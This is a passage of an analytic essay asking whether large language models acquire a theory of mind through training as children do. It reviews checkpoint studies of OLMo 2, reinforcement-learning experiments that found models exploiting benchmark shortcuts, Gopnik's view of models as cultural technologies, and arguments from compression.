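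*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026) identifies a group of attention heads in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that detect when an earlier representation no longer matches the world. These heads affect the model's answers whether the representation is someone's belief or a photograph. Sahin concludes that models may solve classic false-belief tasks with a general mechanism for detecting such mismatches. This fits other evidence that models handle beliefs and pictures in similar ways.

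The brain-imaging method would tend to miss these heads because it selects units that respond differently to beliefs and photographs, and these heads respond to both alike. That selection rule suits a search for components used only for reasoning about minds, which the modular version of theory-theory requires. Other versions allow a theory of minds to use general-purpose components, as long as something connects a person's belief, but not a photograph's content, to what the person wants and does.

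A more telling experiment would alter that connection instead of just disabling it. A researcher could use the false-belief stories to find the relevant units in the model, then change them so that the model treats Tom as knowing where his keys are. If those units carry beliefs into a general theory, the same change should make the model treat Ben as aware of the glitch and predict that he will no longer think Nora is trying to cheat him. Its answers about the bus schedule and the contents of the boxes should stay the same. General damage to reasoning or attention would be very unlikely to produce that pattern.

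## Whether training builds a theory as childhood learning does

According to child-as-scientist theory-theory, children develop their theory of mind by replacing earlier theories that turn out to be wrong. A three-year-old who thinks that people always act on how things really are will see them look for things in the wrong cupboard. She can explain away a few such cases, but in time she will need the idea that people can be mistaken. Language models also change in response to their errors, which raises the question of whether training builds a theory in the same way.

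### Evidence, error and experiment

In pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, its evidence is the text, and its error at each step is

loss = −log P(the token that actually comes next).

Suppose a story says that Maxi goes to the old cupboard. A model that gave "old" a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 (using natural logarithms), and one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.1. Training then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A character's unexpected action therefore changes the model, as a person's unexpected action may change a child's mind.

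Training adjusts a language model after an unexpected adjective in the same way as after a wrong prediction about a person. The procedure doesn't treat mistakes about people separately or identify which idea about people caused them. The small size of each adjustment is a less important difference from childhood learning, since Gopnik and Wellman also describe children as gradually shifting their confidence from one hypothesis to another. The bigger difference is that a model in training may have no hypothesis about minds for the evidence to count against.

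Children can also experiment. A girl can hide her brother's shoe and watch where he looks, or tell a fib and see who believes it, whereas a model in pretraining has no effect on the text it reads next. Pearl's work on the limits of learning causes from passive data is one reason to think this difference matters, though a model does read about other people's experiments.

Reinforcement learning, which usually comes after pretraining, is closer to experimenting. The model writes several answers to a question, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. But this tests the model's answers rather than its ideas about Maxi. If it answers that he will look in the new cupboard, it gets only a low score and doesn't see him walk to the old one. It can therefore learn which answers score well, but those answers reflect how minds work only if the questions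 are well made.

### Belief questions at different points in training

OLMo 2's developers released checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved at many points in training, so researchers can see when an ability appears. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 scored above 80% on a grammar test after training on 0.05% of its pretraining text, but did not beat chance on the false-belief passages about David's wine until 12.5%. (They describe this as about 25 times as long, but 12.5% is 250 times 0.05%.) Its grammar score then stayed steady, while its false-belief score kept rising and falling.

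Rivière and colleagues compared OLMo 2 with the Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, as did the smallest OLMo 2 tested, despite its larger training set. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, towards the end of the main stage of pretraining. By then they had been trained on far more words than anyone reads or hears in a lifetime.

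The 13-billion-parameter version generally learned to say where an object was at the start and end of a story before it did well on questions about false beliefs. Working out that David is mistaken about the wine requires knowing that it moved, so we would expect this order whether the model was acquiring a theory or only getting better at following stories.

A theory that the model held and later gave up would be better evidence of theory revision. The table, calculated from Kouwenhoven and colleagues' results, shows how often, at the end of pretraining, OLMo 2 models of four sizes (in billions of weights) chose the object's original location.

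| The character | Passage ends with | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the move | Action verb | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| Watched the move | Action verb | 23% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| Missed the move | "Thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| Watched the move | "Thinks" | 25% | 31% | 81% | 65% |

When the passage ended with an action verb, the 7-billion-parameter version almost always had the character go to where the object really was, as a typical three-year-old would. But three-year-olds make this mistake whether adults ask where Maxi will look or what he will think, while the model avoided it about half the time when the verb was "thinks". So its answers are poor evidence of a simpler theory of action. The 32-billion version relied more on the story than the 13-billion version did. With an action verb, what the character saw changed its answers by 58 percentage points,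 compared with 44 for the smaller model. However, comparing models of different sizes doesn't show how a single model develops.

Rivière and colleagues found some sudden changes within a single model's training. Late in pretraining, the 13-billion-parameter version abruptly improved on false-belief passages with action verbs and got worse on true-belief passages with "thinks". It may have learned that people can hold false beliefs and overapplied this, like a child who learns the past tense and starts saying "goed". Or it may have become more likely to choose the original location in general.

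The model's other answers fit the second explanation better. Throughout pretraining, when asked who had first put the object away, it tended to name the person who later moved it. Yet it best handled the beliefs of the person who had put the object away. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have overlapping sensitivities rather than a unified ability. Testing the five steps that preschoolers go through would allow a closer comparison, but neither study did this.

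### A model trained on theory-of-mind questions

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) tried to teach theory of mind directly by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion weights. The model received 1 point for a right answer and 0.1 for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

The training questions came from three datasets. Hi-ToM consists of program-generated stories in which people come and go and move objects. Its questions nest up to four beliefs, such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. FANToM consists of conversations that people join and leave. ExploreToM's stories come from a program that searches for difficult ones. Sarangi and Salam trained a separate copy of the model on each of the seven possible combinations of datasets, using 900 examples from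 each dataset.

The researchers kept some tests out of training, including OpenToM (a set of longer stories) and FANToM's list questions, which ask for the names of everyone who knows a fact or could answer a question. The table shows accuracy for four of the trained copies and for the untrained model, which they prompted to reason step by step.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on Hi-ToM | Trained on FANToM | Trained on ExploreToM | Trained on all three |
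|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 44.4% | 82.9% | 41.7% | 37.1% | 81.2% |
| FANToM | 27.0% | 18.5% | 91.5% | 14.5% | 92.0% |
| ExploreToM | 57.5% | 56.9% | 54.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| OpenToM (held out) | 59.2% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 60.0% | 59.4% |
| FANToM lists (held out) | 43.0% | 45.8% | 40.9% | 43.2% | 41.8% |

Each copy improved greatly on the datasets it was trained on and hardly at all on anything else. The seven copies scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on OpenToM, and with about 600 questions, chance alone could shift a score by a couple of points.

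The copy trained on FANToM got over 90% of its two-choice questions right but did slightly worse than before on the list questions, which are about the same conversations. If it had learned to track who knows what, both scores should have risen. Before training, the model got only 27% of the two-choice questions right, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it probably favoured the wrong option. Training could have raised that score considerably just by reversing the preference.

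On Hi-ToM, before training, the model correctly answered 65.8% of questions about one person's belief and 34.2% of those with four nested beliefs. After training on one, two and three levels, it scored 73.3%, 77.5% and 86.7% on those levels and 94.2% on the fourth, which was not in its training. Sarangi and Salam think it exploited patterns in the stories, because someone who was really reasoning about minds should find the deeper questions harder.

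Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) identified one such pattern in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. The answer to a Hi-ToM question is nearly always where the object was when the first person named in the question left. A model can ignore Emma and Jack when asked where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. This rule gives the right answer to 95% of the questions, and to 99% of those with three or four nested beliefs. But the model can't have learned only this rule. The rule is close to correct reasoning for questions about one person, yet training only on four-level questions cut the model's score on one-level questions to 35%.

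Sarangi and Salam's experiment shows that rewarding a small model for right answers doesn't necessarily give it a general theory when easier rules earn the same reward. It doesn't show that a small model can't learn one, since Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in all three training datasets. It is even weaker evidence about large models, because Sarangi and Salam tested only one model and trained it on at most 2,700 examples.

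### Cleaner data and larger models

Zhong and colleagues looked for shortcuts by asking a language model to suggest some and checking how many questions could be answered with each. They found serious ones in four of eight popular datasets. They then trained the same Qwen model on OpenToM, which had passed the check, by having it write out its reasoning before answering and rewarding it for right answers.

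This time some of the improvement carried over. The model's score rose from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, a set of conversations with questions about intentions and emotions as well as beliefs, and from 62.0% to 71.0% on ExploreToM. When trained to give the right answers without reasoning, the model scored 56.8% on ToMATO and 63.5% on ExploreToM. This is modest evidence of a general ability, because the gain on ToMATO is small and ExploreToM has known shortcuts.

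Zhong and colleagues got more encouraging results when they made small edits to stories that reversed the right answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, the score of the model trained with reasoning fell from 89.1% to 81.2%, while that of the model trained only on answers fell from 83.1% to 66.0%. The model trained with reasoning evidently relied more on details that mattered to the answer, at least in the kind of story it was trained on.

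Models can also transfer to a new dataset without much reasoning about minds. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models on Hi-ToM and ExploreToM and tested them on ToMi, the plain version of the Maxi task. Reinforcement learning raised the seven-billion-parameter model's score from 54.7% to 74.0%, but training it on the right answers alone raised it to 80.9%. A smaller model nearly doubled its Hi-ToM score while its responses became 88% shorter. ToMi's stories are very similar to Hi-ToM's, so the same shortcuts may work on both.

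In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 14 billion weights to write an if-then rule before answering, such as "If Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk, she will make the latte with it." The training rewarded correct answers and rules in the proper form. Accuracy averaged 74.2% across models and datasets, compared with 67.0% for free-form reasoning. Training models to copy ready-made rules worked less well than training them on answers alone, so learning to write a rule didn't reliably teach them to use it.

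The rules from models with at least three billion weights usually helped a different model, GPT-4o-mini, answer the same questions. But each rule was about one story, and the reward didn't depend on whether the rule was true or whether the model used it. Oh and colleagues also tested the models on new questions from the datasets they were trained on, so the results don't show whether the models had learned a principle they could apply elsewhere.

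*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* covers much more capable systems, including GPT-5. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, and the paper attributes these models' greater robustness to a more reliable ability to find the right solution, not to fundamentally new ways of reasoning about minds. If that is right, reinforcement learning mostly helps models use what they learned in pretraining. A much larger model could then already have acquired a theory from text, even though reinforcement learning failed to build one in a small model.

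### Gopnik on imitation and truth

Alison Gopnik, who helped develop the child-as-scientist view, doesn't think language models learn as children do. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue that these models are cultural technologies, meaning tools for passing on what people already know, and that asking whether they are intelligent agents is the wrong approach.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large AI models to print, libraries and markets. A market price, for example, summarizes what many buyers and sellers know without having any knowledge itself. People perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it and revise those models as evidence comes in. Language models, on this view, only generate likely text, and they make things up because they have no conception of truth and falsity.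 Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't seek the truth as people do, but in March 2025 they thought systems designed to do so were still very far from human abilities.

Pretraining and childhood learning differ in what drives them. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what someone wrote about Maxi, even if the writer was wrong about him. If every book said that redheads were quick-tempered, a model trained on those books would learn to predict that description. A child who read them could check the claim by meeting redheads.

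However, the contrast is less sharp for folk psychology than for a subject like the behaviour of magnets. Gopnik and Wellman's own evidence, from deaf children and from Chinese and American families, suggests that children learn a lot about minds from what people say. The goal of pretraining also does not settle what a model has to represent to achieve it.

### What compression rewards

Farrell and colleagues call large models "lossy JPEGs" of their training data, after the image files that save space by discarding detail. The strongest reply is that the best way to compress data is sometimes to work out what produced them. A JPEG stores a photograph of a pendulum as patterns of light and dark, but a program that used the laws of motion could store a whole film of the pendulum as little more than a length, a starting angle and a picture of the background.

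Predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically the same task, because an ideal code stores a text in

−log₂ P(text) bits,

which is the model's total loss on that text, measured in bits. Suppose that characters in stories always have ten possible actions, and that 90% of the time they do what their beliefs and desires favour. The other nine actions share the remaining 10% equally. Without any principle about how people act, storing each action takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. With the principle, it takes on average

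0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂ 90 ≈ 0.79 bits.

If the principle takes 1,000 bits to store, it will have saved that many after about 400 stories, not counting what it takes to work out each character's beliefs and desires. The writers used folk psychology to decide what their characters would do, so recovering their theory is one way to compress the stories.

Compression favours any simple rule that predicts the text, whether or not the author used that rule, so it need not produce a theory of mind. A program produced the Hi-ToM stories from templates, so a shortcut much simpler than a theory of nested beliefs predicts the answers almost perfectly. A network with billions of weights also has room for many narrow rules, so it may not have to replace them with a general one to save space. The argument that compression leads to a theory is strongest for text so varied that no collection of shortcuts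 predicts it as well as the theory does. That gives us more reason to expect a theory from pretraining on a huge range of human writing than from practice on a few thousand similar questions.

### Having a theory without building it

A model could have a theory of minds even if its training were nothing like a scientist's work, just as people could on the modular version of theory-theory. A less demanding version of theory-theory could therefore be right about language models even if the child-as-scientist view were wrong. A model could also go through surprises and distinct stages in training yet end up with only a good set of shortcuts.

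On the Evans–Davies account, whether a system has tacit knowledge depends only on its current internal states and what they do. This seems right, because if an engineer copies a trained model's weights onto another computer, the copy has whatever theory the original has, even though the copy never went through training.
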